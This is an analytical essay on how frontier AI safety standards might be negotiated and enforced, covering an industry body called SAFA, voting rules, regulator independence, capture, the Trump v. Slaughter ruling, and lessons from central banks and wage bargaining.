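Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that in 2026 the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find industry consensus before it would get involved. This is nearly the opposite of threatening to regulate developers if they fail to agree, because a developer that wants neither a common standard nor a regulator can avoid both by withholding its consent. Meta is the most likely to do this, since ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body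 By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

Meyer's study shows that a believable threat can also destroy an agreement. In the 1990s, European freight travelled in many incompatible types of container. Companies that combined road and rail transport negotiated a common design in a committee of CEN, a European standards body. In May 1997 they provisionally agreed on a container that held up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 for the equivalent international one. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design officially, and hinted that it might later subsidise its use or make it compulsory.

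Road hauliers, coastal shippers and barge operators had stayed out of the talks because taking part was expensive. Now they joined, either to change a design they might soon have to use or to block it. Barge operators, for instance, complained that their barges could fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four. The consensus collapsed and CEN never called a vote. Opponents also persuaded the Council, which represents the member states, to drop the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2008.

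Meyer concludes from this that a threat brings in firms whose preferences are incompatible and gives opponents new places to block a decision. The second problem was especially bad in the container case because the Commission couldn't compel anyone without the approval of the Council and the European Parliament. It had also never made clear what it would do. A regulator that already had the legal power to impose a published fallback would give opponents far fewer chances to stop it.

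The first problem is harder to avoid. The provisional container agreement took long negotiations even though most firms with conflicting preferences were absent, and Meyer thinks their absence helped. SAFA may also start without the developers most likely to object. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among the first companies SAFA assesses, although its standards could apply to them later. If a government made those standards compulsory, these developers would have strong reason to try to renegotiate them. It would be safer to settle who must take part before negotiations begin, even if a larger group takes longer to agree.

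### Voting rules

Unanimity gives every firm a veto, which favours the firm happiest with the disagreement point. With no fallback, that firm is C, which holds the standard to 4 or less. In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2002) find something similar when a regulator negotiates with several firms. They call it the "toughest firm principle", because the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. But if the regulator will impose 8 at no extra cost to the firms, A has the least to lose by refusing and can use its veto to keep the standard strict.

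Under majority rule the middle firm, B, gets its preferred standard of 5, because B and C vote down anything stricter and A and B vote down anything laxer. The regulator's threat to impose 8 doesn't change this, since B and C can still outvote A and adopt 5. So in this example majority rule produces a stricter standard than unanimity when there is no fallback, and a laxer one when the regulator is ready to impose 8. If the regulator can reject anything below 8, however, the voting rule matters much less.

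A majority also has to keep the losing firm from leaving. A standard of 5 is worth −12.5 to C, so C would leave a voluntary body that adopted it, and only the law can make C comply.

Firms could instead weight their votes by revenue or computing power. Unequal weights don't change the result as long as any two of the three firms can form a majority. With 40, 35 and 25 votes out of 100, for example, the result is still 5. If one firm has more than half the votes, it gets the standard it prefers, which is 10 for A and 2 for C. Weighting by size can lead to a stricter standard, because a large developer can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more customers and may vote for an expensive rule because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

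Admission rules can matter as much as the weights. If two more firms like C joined and each firm had one vote, the middle preference would fall from 5 to 2. According to 李, SAFA had not yet settled its membership rules in September 2026, and some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models.

### What the firms know

The regulator in the example knows each firm's costs, but a real regulator would have to ask the firms. Thomas lists other information relevant to judging risk that developers keep to themselves, including their training data, reinforcement learning techniques, and safety and capability test results. Some of this is practical knowledge that staff have never written down. Developers also learn about their own near misses before anyone else does, as OpenAI did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

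A firm can gain by misreporting what it knows. Suppose there is no fallback and C claims that its c is 10 instead of 5. If the others believe it, they will think C accepts nothing above 2, when in fact it would accept up to 4. If they then offer the most they think it will accept, C gets exactly its favourite standard. Firms have a similar reason to exaggerate their costs to a regulator that is still deciding on its fallback. A firm that has already paid for a safeguard may also overstate the danger of doing without it, so that its rivals have to buy it as well.

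Bargaining among rivals exposes some exaggerated claims about the burden of safety measures. If one developer claims that monitoring takes up 20% of its computing power and another manages with 5%, the second can say so. But it has little reason to speak up if both want a lax standard, and a regulator that hears the same complaint from every firm can't tell whether it is true.

A voting procedure can remove part of the temptation to lie. If each firm names a strictness and the middle number becomes the standard, none of the three gains by lying. C can name 0 instead of 2, but the middle number is still 5, and naming anything above 5 would move the standard further from what C wants. This works when the firms disagree only about strictness, but not if they can trade concessions, for example by accepting a tougher rule on containment in return for a looser one on incident reports.

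A regulator can also learn the truth by letting a firm prove it. *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements* (González, 2011) treats joining an agreement as a costly form of certification that shows the regulator how polluting a firm is. Similarly, a developer that admits outside evaluators gives the regulator better evidence than its own word, as long as the developer doesn't choose what they see.

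### Who speaks for those who bear the risk

Even honest firms would choose a standard too lax for the public, because the people a model might harm have no vote. The three firms' combined value from a standard of strictness s is 30s − 4s², which is highest at s = 3.75. Suppose that each unit of strictness also spares outsiders harm worth 34. The best standard for the firms and outsiders combined is then s = 8.

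A well-meaning regulator might still give up some of that protection. A negotiated standard of 6.1 is worth about 242 to firms and outsiders combined, whereas an imposed standard of 8 is worth only 211, because imposition itself reduces the firms' combined payoff by 45. A regulator that cared only about the total would accept 6.1 if the alternative were imposition. Compared with the imposed standard, the firms would be about 95 better off and outsiders about 65 worse off. An agreed standard of 8 would be worth more than either, at 256, but someone would have to insist on it.

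Outsiders could have votes on the body that writes the standard. Thomas proposes one board seat for each member firm, plus independent directors whom the supervising agency must approve. If two directors who favoured 8 joined A, B and C, the five preferences would be 2, 5, 8, 8 and 10, and a majority would adopt 8. American finance has a precedent for this kind of board. After a trading scandal in 1994, the Securities and Exchange Commission required more diverse boards, including seats reserved for the public. But independent directors who depend on the firms for every test result may simply vote with them.

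The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite addressed this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) with a proposal they call tripartism, which makes public-interest groups a third party to regulation, alongside the regulator and the firms. A group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and a firm, and has the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

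Their argument starts from a weakness of cooperative regulation. Officials who deal with the same few firms for years can come to trust them and settle problems without a fight, but this closeness also makes capture easier, where the regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates. A group with the regulator's information can see when officials are too lenient, and because the group can sue, a firm can no longer rely on winning over the officials alone.

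A firm can capture the group too, with donations, jobs or flattering access. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to make the group's seat contestable, so that a rival organisation can accuse the current holder of becoming too lenient and take its place. This works only if rivals have enough expertise and independence to notice the leniency.

Frontier AI may not have many independent experts. Asianet Newsable names Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers to SAFA. Barnes heads METR, which also assesses OpenAI from the inside. Christiano advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Neither tie is evidence of capture, but if the same few experts help write the standard, check compliance and advise the government, a public-interest group will struggle to find anyone else qualified to judge their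 work.

Tripartism also depends on information being fairly safe to share. Some test results on frontier models could help an attacker build a weapon or break into a network, and rival developers would want to see the rest. A regulator could let only a few vetted representatives of each group see the sensitive results. But the group's other members would then have to take their word for what the results contained, and a competing organisation would find it much harder to show that the representatives had been too lenient.

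## What makes a regulator independent and what independence achieves

The threat of a strict fallback affects negotiations only if firms believe the regulator will carry it out. In the three-firm example, a well-meaning regulator preferred a negotiated standard of 6.1 to imposing 8, so firms that know its preferences have little reason to offer 8. Independence can make the regulator's threat more believable. It can also stop the firms from deciding what the fallback contains, but arrangements that achieve one of these aims often don't help with the other.

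### Three kinds of independence

A regulator is independent of the firms it oversees if those firms cannot reward or punish its officials for their decisions. It is independent of elected politicians if they cannot dictate its decisions in individual cases, although the legislature can still change the law. Its expertise is independent if it can judge technical questions without relying on the firms' accounts of their models.

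A body can have any one of these without the other two. An American state attorney general who sues a developer has no obligations to the company, but most attorneys general are elected politicians, and they would need hired experts and the company's own records to understand a training run. SAFA's founders plan for it to answer to no government, but they are themselves developers, and much of its knowledge would come from them. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff to test frontier models itself, but it is part of a government department and sees unreleased models only because developers choose to show them.

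### Why firms may not believe a government

Suppose a government announces that in two years it will ban any frontier model without certified containment, which would cost the industry 20 to build. If developers have built it by the deadline, enforcing the ban adds no further cost. If they haven't, a ban would shut down systems that hospitals and banks depend on, a loss to the public of 100, while postponing the ban would leave a risk of harm worth 60. The government would then postpone the ban because that is the smaller loss.

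The developers can make the same comparison two years earlier, so instead of spending 20 to remove the risk, they spend it on more capable models. These attract more customers, which makes a ban even more costly. The public is left with a risk worth 60.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice in advance but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem can prevent even a competent government that wants exactly what its citizens want from achieving the best outcome. Their example is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they expect it to protect any houses that exist, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees.

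A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem, because it would apply before there were any houses to protect. For AI, the equivalent is requiring developers to get a licence before they train a model. Refusing a licence would disappoint the developer, but it wouldn't disrupt services such as hospitals, because they wouldn't depend on the model yet.

Foreign competition gives governments another reason to relax safety standards. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes and rejects a widespread belief among policymakers that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. Even if the belief is mistaken, developers who expect ministers to hold it have more reason to doubt that a strict deadline will stay in place.

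### Delegating to someone stricter

Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is inflation. The version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) starts from the assumption that unemployment falls below its normal rate, u*, only when inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed wages. The policymaker would like unemployment to be ku*, where k is less than 1. Once wages are fixed, it is therefore tempted to create some inflation. Everybody expects this and sets wages accordingly, so unemployment stays at u* and inflation settles at

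α(1 − k)u*/γ.

Here α measures how strongly surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and γ measures how much the policymaker dislikes inflation compared with unemployment. If normal unemployment is 6%, the policymaker wants 3%, and α and γ are both 1, inflation is 3% and unemployment stays at 6%.

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. With a γ of 3, inflation falls to 1% and average unemployment is unchanged. But such a banker does less to protect jobs when the economy suffers an unexpected shock.

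In the three-firm example, each unit of strictness spared outsiders harm worth 34, and imposing a standard cost the firms 45 in total. To apply the same idea here, suppose the official in charge gives the harm to outsiders more weight than the public does.

| Weight on harm to outsiders | Laxest agreement the official prefers to imposing 8 | Standard the official would choose if free to |
|---|---|---|
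| 1 (the same as the public) | 4.6 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 16.5 |

Firms can keep the standard down to 4.6 when they face an official who shares the public's values. An official who gives the harm three times as much weight raises it to 7.4, but would impose 16.5, about twice what is best for firms and outsiders combined, if free to choose the standard. It is therefore safer for the legislature to set the aim of the fallback and let a strict official decide only how to test for it and whether the firms have met it. Economists call this instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence.

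The economist Bennett McCallum objected that delegation merely relocates the commitment problem, since a government that would have given way can dismiss the official or repeal the law. Delegation therefore helps only to the extent that dismissal and repeal are slow, public or illegal, which depends on how the legislature designs the regulator.

### Appointment, money and the courts

Rules on appointing and removing regulators mainly protect their independence from politicians. For most of the past century, the standard American example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the FTC's founding act provided for five commissioners from both parties and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President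 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, telling them only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president was entitled to do so and that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional. The dissenting justices warned that other bodies would lose their protection too, and DLA Piper (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among them. The Court left an exception for agencies that exercise no executive power. An AI institute that only publishes test results might qualify, but a regulator that fines developers or orders them to stop training almost certainly would not.

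The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, kept its protection for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court allowed Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, to stay in office while her case continues. Jones Day (2026) explains that the ruling rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) adds that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. An AI regulator has no such tradition. Congress can therefore no longer make an AI enforcement agency fully independent of the president, at least not by protecting its leaders from dismissal. Other countries can still do so if their constitutions allow it.

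Long terms of office also make regulators more independent of politicians, because an official can outlast the government that appointed them. FTC commissioners, for example, serve seven-year terms. But a long term gives little protection if the president can end it at any time. A ban on reappointment removes the temptation to please whoever would decide on a second term. Long service also gives officials time to develop expertise.

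Independent funding is harder to arrange. If the legislature sets the budget each year, politicians can cut the funding of a regulator whose decisions they dislike. A levy on developers avoids this, but it exposes the regulator to pressure from the firms unless the law fixes the amount and makes payment compulsory. The Federal Reserve funds itself with income from the securities it holds, but an AI regulator could not do this.

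Good pay mainly serves independence of expertise. A regulator on ordinary civil service salaries will struggle to hire people whom developers also want, and those it does hire may use the job to get a better one. Congress lets several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, pay more than the normal scale. Revolving-door rules, which restrict moves between a regulator and the firms, protect independence from firms but can reduce the regulator's expertise. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. A ban on working for any developer would be much stronger, but it would deter many of the few people who understand frontier models from joining the regulator.

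A narrow mandate protects a regulator from both firms and politicians, because outsiders can see when it strays from its task. Wilkins (2026), in *Central Bank Independence*, defines independence as operational freedom to pursue a clear mandate set by public authorities, paired with hard accountability. She contrasts monetary policy, where the public can compare inflation with its target, with financial stability, where success often means that a crisis did not happen and weaknesses may surface only years later. AI safety is much closer to financial stability. A regulator with a mandate to "prevent catastrophe" could fail for years before anyone noticed. Its mandate should therefore include requirements that people can check sooner, such as whether developers report incidents on time and can stop a training run when ordered to.

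Judicial review lets a court examine whether a regulator kept within its powers and gave adequate reasons. It can protect a rule from a change of government. In 1981 the American road safety agency, under the new Reagan administration, repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and two years later the Supreme Court found that it had not justified the repeal. A public-interest group with the right to sue can use review to challenge a regulator that is too close to the firms. But developers can also use it to challenge an imposed standard, and the prospect of a long court case is one reason a regulator may be tempted to accept a weak agreement instead. Judges may also overrule the regulator on technical questions that they are poorly placed to decide.

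### How a weak standard can reduce safety

Even a regulator that always carries out its threats can do harm if it sets the standard too low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the interaction between G, which develops a general-purpose AI system, and D, a downstream firm that adapts it for a use such as healthcare. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both firms. G then invests in safety and performance, D invests further in both, and they share the revenue. If either firm abandons the product, both get nothing.

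In the simplest version, the firms invest only in safety. Let g be the level that G reaches and d the final level after D's work. If the two split the revenue equally, and the revenue equals the final level of safety, their payoffs are

G: d/2 − g²

D: d/2 − (d − g)².

Without regulation, G brings the product's safety to 0.25 and D raises it to 0.5. If the regulator requires D to reach 0.49, the product ends up less safe, even though it would have exceeded that minimum without the rule. G knows that D must reach 0.49 whatever G does, so G invests nothing and leaves all the work to D. D then does the legal minimum because it still makes a tiny profit.

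| Minimum levels | G reaches | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for D | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for G and 1 for D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss in this example is small, but with these payoffs any minimum for D between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A minimum just above 0.375 would cut safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue that gives each firm a share, some weak minimum for D backfires. They prove the same for the fuller model, which includes performance, when costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation.

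Strict minimums for both firms double safety and leave both better off. The firms could not have achieved this with a promise, because if G invested 0.5 expecting D to reach 1 as agreed, D would earn more by stopping at 0.75. That would leave G with 0.125, less than it gets with no agreement. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm needs a guarantee that the other will do its part, and regulation provides it.

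The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that both firms know each other's costs, that nobody breaks the rules and that either firm's safety work can replace the other's. It also assumes that D can only add safety, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can damage its safeguards. It includes only one general-purpose developer, so it leaves out the race between rivals. It has little bearing on containment during training, which no downstream firm can provide. It is more relevant to released AI models, where it is a good argument against regulating only the businesses that use them.

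A weak fallback can also backfire when rivals bargain under unanimity, for a different reason. With no fallback, the three firms in the earlier example settle at about 2.8. If the regulator promises to impose 2 when talks fail, firm C refuses every offer and gets its favourite standard, 2. A fallback should therefore be clearly stricter than what the firms would agree on or do on their own, and it should apply to the developer of the model. But it can also be too strict. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum above 2 for D would make the product unprofitable, and the firms would abandon it. That might be the right outcome for a very dangerous model, but the regulator should choose it deliberately.

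Weak rules may have political effects that neither model includes. A forum post from June 2026, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, suggests that they could make stronger rules seem normal or persuade people that the problem is already solved. It finds the evidence unclear.

### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and that regulators mostly serve them. Politicians need votes and money. A rule that moves a large sum from millions of consumers to a few firms gives each firm a strong reason to lobby for it, while each consumer loses too little to organise against it. Besides subsidies, firms want the state to keep out new competitors. Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s, and found that the limits broadly matched the relative power of farmers, who used trucks, and railways,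 which competed with trucks.

On this theory, a leading developer that asks for strict safety rules may be trying to burden its smaller rivals. But in Laufer and colleagues' model, honest firms have a reason to ask for the same rules.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complain that scholars often diagnose capture simply because a decision pleased an industry. They ask for three things: a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused the shift. If a regulator imposed a standard of 6 instead of 8, a critic would have to show that 8 was better for the public and that developers' pressure, rather than new evidence about costs, explained the change. An official's former job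 at a developer would justify a closer look but would not prove capture.

This test is perhaps too demanding for frontier AI, where the firms hold much of the evidence about what the public interest requires. A regulator that waited for proof before protecting itself would probably wait too long. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish the regulator, because the public would then be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the firms have diluted the rules, but the rules still do some good.

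### The democratic objection

Chief Justice John Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that whatever protects a regulator from politicians also protects it from voters. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes him as saying that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power, because only then are they accountable to him, and he to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling turns the president's duty to carry out the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them. Congress, which is also elected, had voted to protect the commissioners.

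Her answer covers who may decide to create an independent regulator, but not when creating one is a good idea. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes conditions for that in *Unelected Power* (2018). The legislature must be able to state the goal clearly enough for the public to monitor it, and society's views on that goal should be fairly stable. Politicians must face a real commitment problem, and the regulator's tools must be likely to work. The regulator must not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. It answers to the legislature for how it does its job. Legislators answer to voters for delegating that job, so they need to understand what they have delegated.

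Tucker also thinks the research inspired by Kydland and Prescott fails to explain why an independent official would stick to the task. He answers that officials with secure jobs may care more about the esteem of their profession and the public than about short-term popularity. This motive works only where people notice and respect a regulator that keeps to its mandate.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The commitment problem is clear, but public views on AI are still forming, and nobody knows how well the available safeguards will work on more capable models. The case for delegation is good for containment, incident reporting and access for outside evaluators, where a legislature can state what it wants and check whether it got it. The case is much weaker for deciding how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical research, or whether to halt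 frontier development. Elected politicians should make those decisions, even though they may later be tempted to reverse them.

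## Evidence from wage bargaining under independent central banks

Rogoff's strict central banker lowers inflation without lasting job losses, provided that wage setters believe the bank and ask for smaller pay rises. In the 1990s several economists and political scientists argued that the outcome also depends on how wage setters are organised. Wage bargaining under an independent central bank resembles negotiating an AI standard with a regulator behind it. Unions and employers bargain over pay, high settlements feed inflation that hurts everyone, and the bank can punish all the bargainers at once by raising interest rates, which slows the economy and reduces employment.

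Hall and Franzese (1998) argued in *Mixed Signals* that an independent central bank's warnings are enough to restrain wages only where bargaining is coordinated, meaning that unions or employers' organisations align pay settlements across the economy. Without such coordination, they argued, the bank has to carry out its threat, and unemployment rises.

### Why small bargainers ignore the bank

A hypothetical economy has 100 equally large unions, each negotiating its own pay. The central bank wants wages to grow by 2%, and for each percentage point of average growth above that, it raises interest rates enough to eliminate 1% of jobs in every industry. If one union wins 5% while the others settle for 2%, the average rises by only 0.03 points. The union's members then lose 0.03% of their jobs, which is little compared with three points of extra pay. But if all 100 unions reason this way, wages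 grow by 5% and the economy loses 3% of its jobs.

Now suppose one union settles first and the other 99 copy it. If the first union takes 5%, 3% of its members lose their jobs when the bank reacts, so the union has a good reason to settle for less.

Small unions also have a defensive reason to ask for more. A union that accepts 2% while the others get 5% will see prices rise faster than its members' pay, so it asks for extra in case the others settle high. Employers agree more easily because they expect inflation to reduce the real cost of the pay rise. A union whose settlement everyone copies doesn't need to ask for this extra.

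Hall and Franzese distinguish two effects of making a central bank independent. The bank becomes stricter, which lowers inflation but reduces employment. Its announcements also become more believable, which can lower inflation without job losses because bargainers moderate their wage claims before the bank has to act. The second effect solves the commitment problem, but in their account it is strong only where bargaining is coordinated.

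### German metalworkers and the Bundesbank

For most of the post-war period in West Germany, IG Metall, the union for metal, car and engineering workers, negotiated the leading wage agreement each year with the employers' federation Gesamtmetall. Other industries followed that agreement, because few unions could hope to do better than one of the strongest, and employers resisted paying more. There were only 17 large unions, and the employers' associations represented 80% of employers.

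During the annual wage round, the central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly commented on the unions' demands, published its view of the economy and warned how it would respond to a high settlement. Negotiators sometimes replied. The metal industry had a particular reason to listen, because high interest rates also pushed up the exchange rate and made its exports more expensive. Even so, negotiators occasionally defied the bank, either to test its resolve or to satisfy union members.

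From 1955 to 1990, Germany averaged 3.7% inflation and 3.1% unemployment, compared with 6.0% and 4.0% across the countries in Hall and Franzese's study. Hall and Franzese give the wage system a large share of the credit, though many people credited the Bundesbank's independence alone. They also concede that strong growth and the memory of hyperinflation in the 1920s may have helped. We can't tell from Germany's experience how much each factor contributed.

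### Eighteen countries from 1955 to 1990

To separate the effects, Hall and Franzese compared 18 mostly rich countries in the OECD. They measured central bank independence by averaging five existing indexes, which cover the bank's legal status and its reputation. They gave each country one of five scores for coordination, from 0 (the United States, Britain, Canada and Ireland) to 1 (Austria, Norway and Sweden). The table gives average inflation and unemployment for the four combinations. It leaves out Belgium and the Netherlands, which had the middle score for coordination.

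| | Low independence | High independence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low coordination** | Inflation 7.5%, unemployment 4.7% (6 countries) | Inflation 4.8%, unemployment 6.1% (2 countries) |
| **High coordination** | Inflation 6.2%, unemployment 2.3% (4 countries) | Inflation 4.8%, unemployment 2.8% (4 countries) |

Countries with independent central banks had lower inflation than other countries, whether wage coordination was low or high. Their unemployment was 1.4 percentage points higher where coordination was low and 0.5 points higher where it was high.

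These averages are fragile because only two countries, the United States and Canada, have an independent bank and little coordination. The comparison group is also very mixed, and includes New Zealand, where unemployment averaged only 1.3%. Without New Zealand, the group's average is 5.3% across five countries, and the difference shrinks from 1.4 points to about 0.8.

Hall and Franzese therefore also ran regressions that allow for trade, income per head, the share of left-wing parties in government and union membership. In the version that uses averages by decade, the estimated effect on unemployment of moving a bank from 0 to 1 on the independence scale is

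9.7 − 10.8c percentage points,

where c is the coordination score. The cost in jobs falls as coordination rises, and disappears at a score of about 0.9. A more realistic change is 0.25, roughly the gap between the Danish and American central banks.

| Coordination score | Change in inflation if independence rises by 0.25 | Change in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 points | +2.4 points |
| 0.5 | −1.0 points | +1.1 points |
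| 1 | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |

The small fall in unemployment at full coordination could easily be due to chance. The broader pattern, in which independence raises unemployment less where wage bargaining is more coordinated, was statistically significant whether Hall and Franzese used averages for the whole period, for decades or for single years. But these three tests overlap more than they appear to, because each country keeps the same coordination score throughout, so even the 612 yearly observations contain only 18 scores. If coordinated countries also differed in some way the regressions leave out, such as their training systems, the apparent effect of coordination could reflect that difference instead.

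### The hump-shaped curve

An older theory predicts that Germany should have done badly. Calmfors and Driffill (1988), in *Bargaining structure, corporatism and macroeconomic performance*, proposed that wages are highest and employment lowest when unions and employers bargain industry by industry. A graph of real wages against the centralisation of bargaining would therefore be hump-shaped.

*Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance* (Calmfors, 1993) explains why bargaining by industry restrains wages less than bargaining by company or by country. If a single carmaker raises pay and then its prices, customers go to its competitors and its workers lose jobs. If the whole country negotiates one pay rise, all prices go up, including those paid by the workers who won the rise. When only the car industry bargains together, neither restraint is strong. All domestic carmakers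 raise their prices at the same time, so buyers have few alternatives, and most of those buyers work in other industries. Foreign competition restores some of the restraint, because carmakers that bargain together still have to compete with imports.

Germany bargained by industry and yet had low unemployment. One explanation is that centralisation differs from coordination. The sociologist Traxler defines centralisation as the level at which parties formally conclude agreements, and coordination as the synchronisation of separate bargaining units. German industries signed separate agreements, but most of them followed the metalworkers. Japanese bargaining is even less centralised but is also coordinated. Unions belong to single companies but negotiate in one "spring offensive", and employers coordinate through their business associations.

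Another explanation is the central bank's monetary policy. *Wage Bargaining, Central Bank Independence, and the Real Effects of Money* (Iversen, 1998) argues that a credible strict policy lowers unemployment where wage bargaining is moderately centralised, because it deters aggressive wage claims. Where bargaining is highly centralised, a strict policy clashes with unions' efforts to redistribute pay between workers, and employment suffers. Where bargaining is very fragmented, the bank's policy makes no difference to employment. Data from 15 OECD countries over 21 years supported the argument.

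Iversen agrees with Hall and Franzese about a country like Germany, but not about the extremes. Hall and Franzese find that independence causes the greatest job losses where bargaining is least coordinated, which is roughly where Iversen expects no effect. They find no clear job losses in Austria, Norway and Sweden, where bargaining was highly centralised and Iversen expects harm. Neither study refutes the other, because they measure different features of bargaining, but a government couldn't safely follow both.

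Cukierman and Lippi (1998), in *Central Bank Independence, Centralization of Wage Bargaining, Inflation and Unemployment*, derive the hump from unions' dislike of inflation. When there are fewer unions, they compete less with each other, which raises wages. But each union also has more influence on inflation, so its fear of inflation restrains it more. If unions dislike inflation enough, these two forces produce a hump. In this model, society does best with an "ultra liberal" central bank that does not fight inflation at all, because unions then have to restrain themselves. Cukierman and Lippi themselves question this result. A later paper, *Monetary Institutions, Monopolistic Competition, Unionized Labour Markets and Economic Performance*, found that result to be the exception. If unions mainly fear that the bank's reaction will put their members out of work, a very strict bank can lower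 both inflation and unemployment.

### What later data did to the findings

Baccaro and Rei (2006), in *Institutional Determinants of Unemployment in OECD Countries*, tested the interaction again with data on 18 countries from 1960 to 1998 and a measure of coordination that changes over time. They found no robust evidence that unemployment fell within a country when its bargaining became more coordinated, or that coordination changed the effect of other institutions, including central bank independence. Restrictive policy by independent central banks was more reliably associated with higher unemployment.

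Italy's score for wage-bargaining coordination rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, and Ireland's rose from 2.3 to 4. Unemployment fell in Ireland but stayed high in Italy.

This result casts serious doubt on Hall and Franzese's estimates, because a comparison within countries removes the fixed national differences that may have biased them. It isn't conclusive, though, because central banks rarely changed their status before the 1990s, so the later test covered few reforms. Baccaro and Rei also found that coordination seemed to slow real wage growth and make wages respond more to unemployment, which supports part of the proposed mechanism even though the expected fall in unemployment did not appear.

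Reviews of the wider literature disagree. Driffill (2006), in *The Centralization of Wage Bargaining Revisited*, maintains that one prediction he made with Calmfors has survived scrutiny, namely that highly coordinated or centralised bargaining leads to wage restraint and low unemployment. Addison (2016), in a review of research on unions, concludes that the performance of both the hump-shaped model and the coordination models "faded through time". The later tests support Addison more, at least on unemployment.

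Weber's *The Unemployment Effect of Central Bank Transparency* separately found that transparency can reduce the harm that a central bank's independence does to employment. This fits Hall and Franzese's view that a bank does less damage when bargainers understand its intentions, but it doesn't show that bargainers need to be coordinated.

### How much applies to AI developers

None of these studies is about AI, so any comparison with AI standards is an extrapolation. Their estimates cannot be used to predict how strict an AI standard would be, but the mechanism is worth comparing. The most important difference between the two settings is whom the authority can punish.

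A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy, so it can't single out a union that asks for too much, and small unions can therefore ignore it. An AI regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen named developers and could fine one of them or stop its training run. That developer would bear the whole penalty, whether or not its rivals had done the same thing. The regulator can therefore deter developers who have never negotiated with each other, so Hall and Franzese's result is not a reason to make them negotiate. A better reason for negotiation is that developers know more about their own models than the regulator does.

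Even a collective penalty might work without an agreement among developers if there are few of them. Soskice and Iversen (2000), in *The Nonneutrality of Monetary Policy with Large Price or Wage Setters*, show that large enough unions moderate their wage claims under a strict central bank even when they bargain independently, because each can see that its own wages affect the whole economy. Similarly, if a regulator halted all frontier training after any serious incident, one of four developers would have much more reason to take care than one of 400.

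Central banks have one advantage over a regulator that targets individual firms, which is that they can raise interest rates without proving that anybody broke a rule. The regulator needs evidence against the developer it wants to punish, and may have to defend that evidence in court.

An AI regulator also has less information than a central bank. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, and anyone can read a wage settlement the day it is signed. German negotiators could guess how the Bundesbank would react because they were looking at much the same numbers. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe in this way, so the comparison with central banks is much better for containment and reporting than for the overall level of risk.

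In wage talks, employers resist high claims because they have to pay them. Developers who negotiate a safety standard face no such opposing side. In this respect they resemble the unions and employers of a single industry, who can agree on a pay rise and leave customers elsewhere to pay for it. But the other half of the hump, where competition between firms restrains wages, does not carry over, because competition between developers tends to weaken safety.

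Because outsiders bear so much of the harm from AI, developers probably respond more to penalties, as the unions do in the later model. If developers feared a catastrophe as much as the public does, they might be careful without a strict regulator, and could even become less careful if they relied on one to prevent the worst, as in Cukierman and Lippi's strange result.

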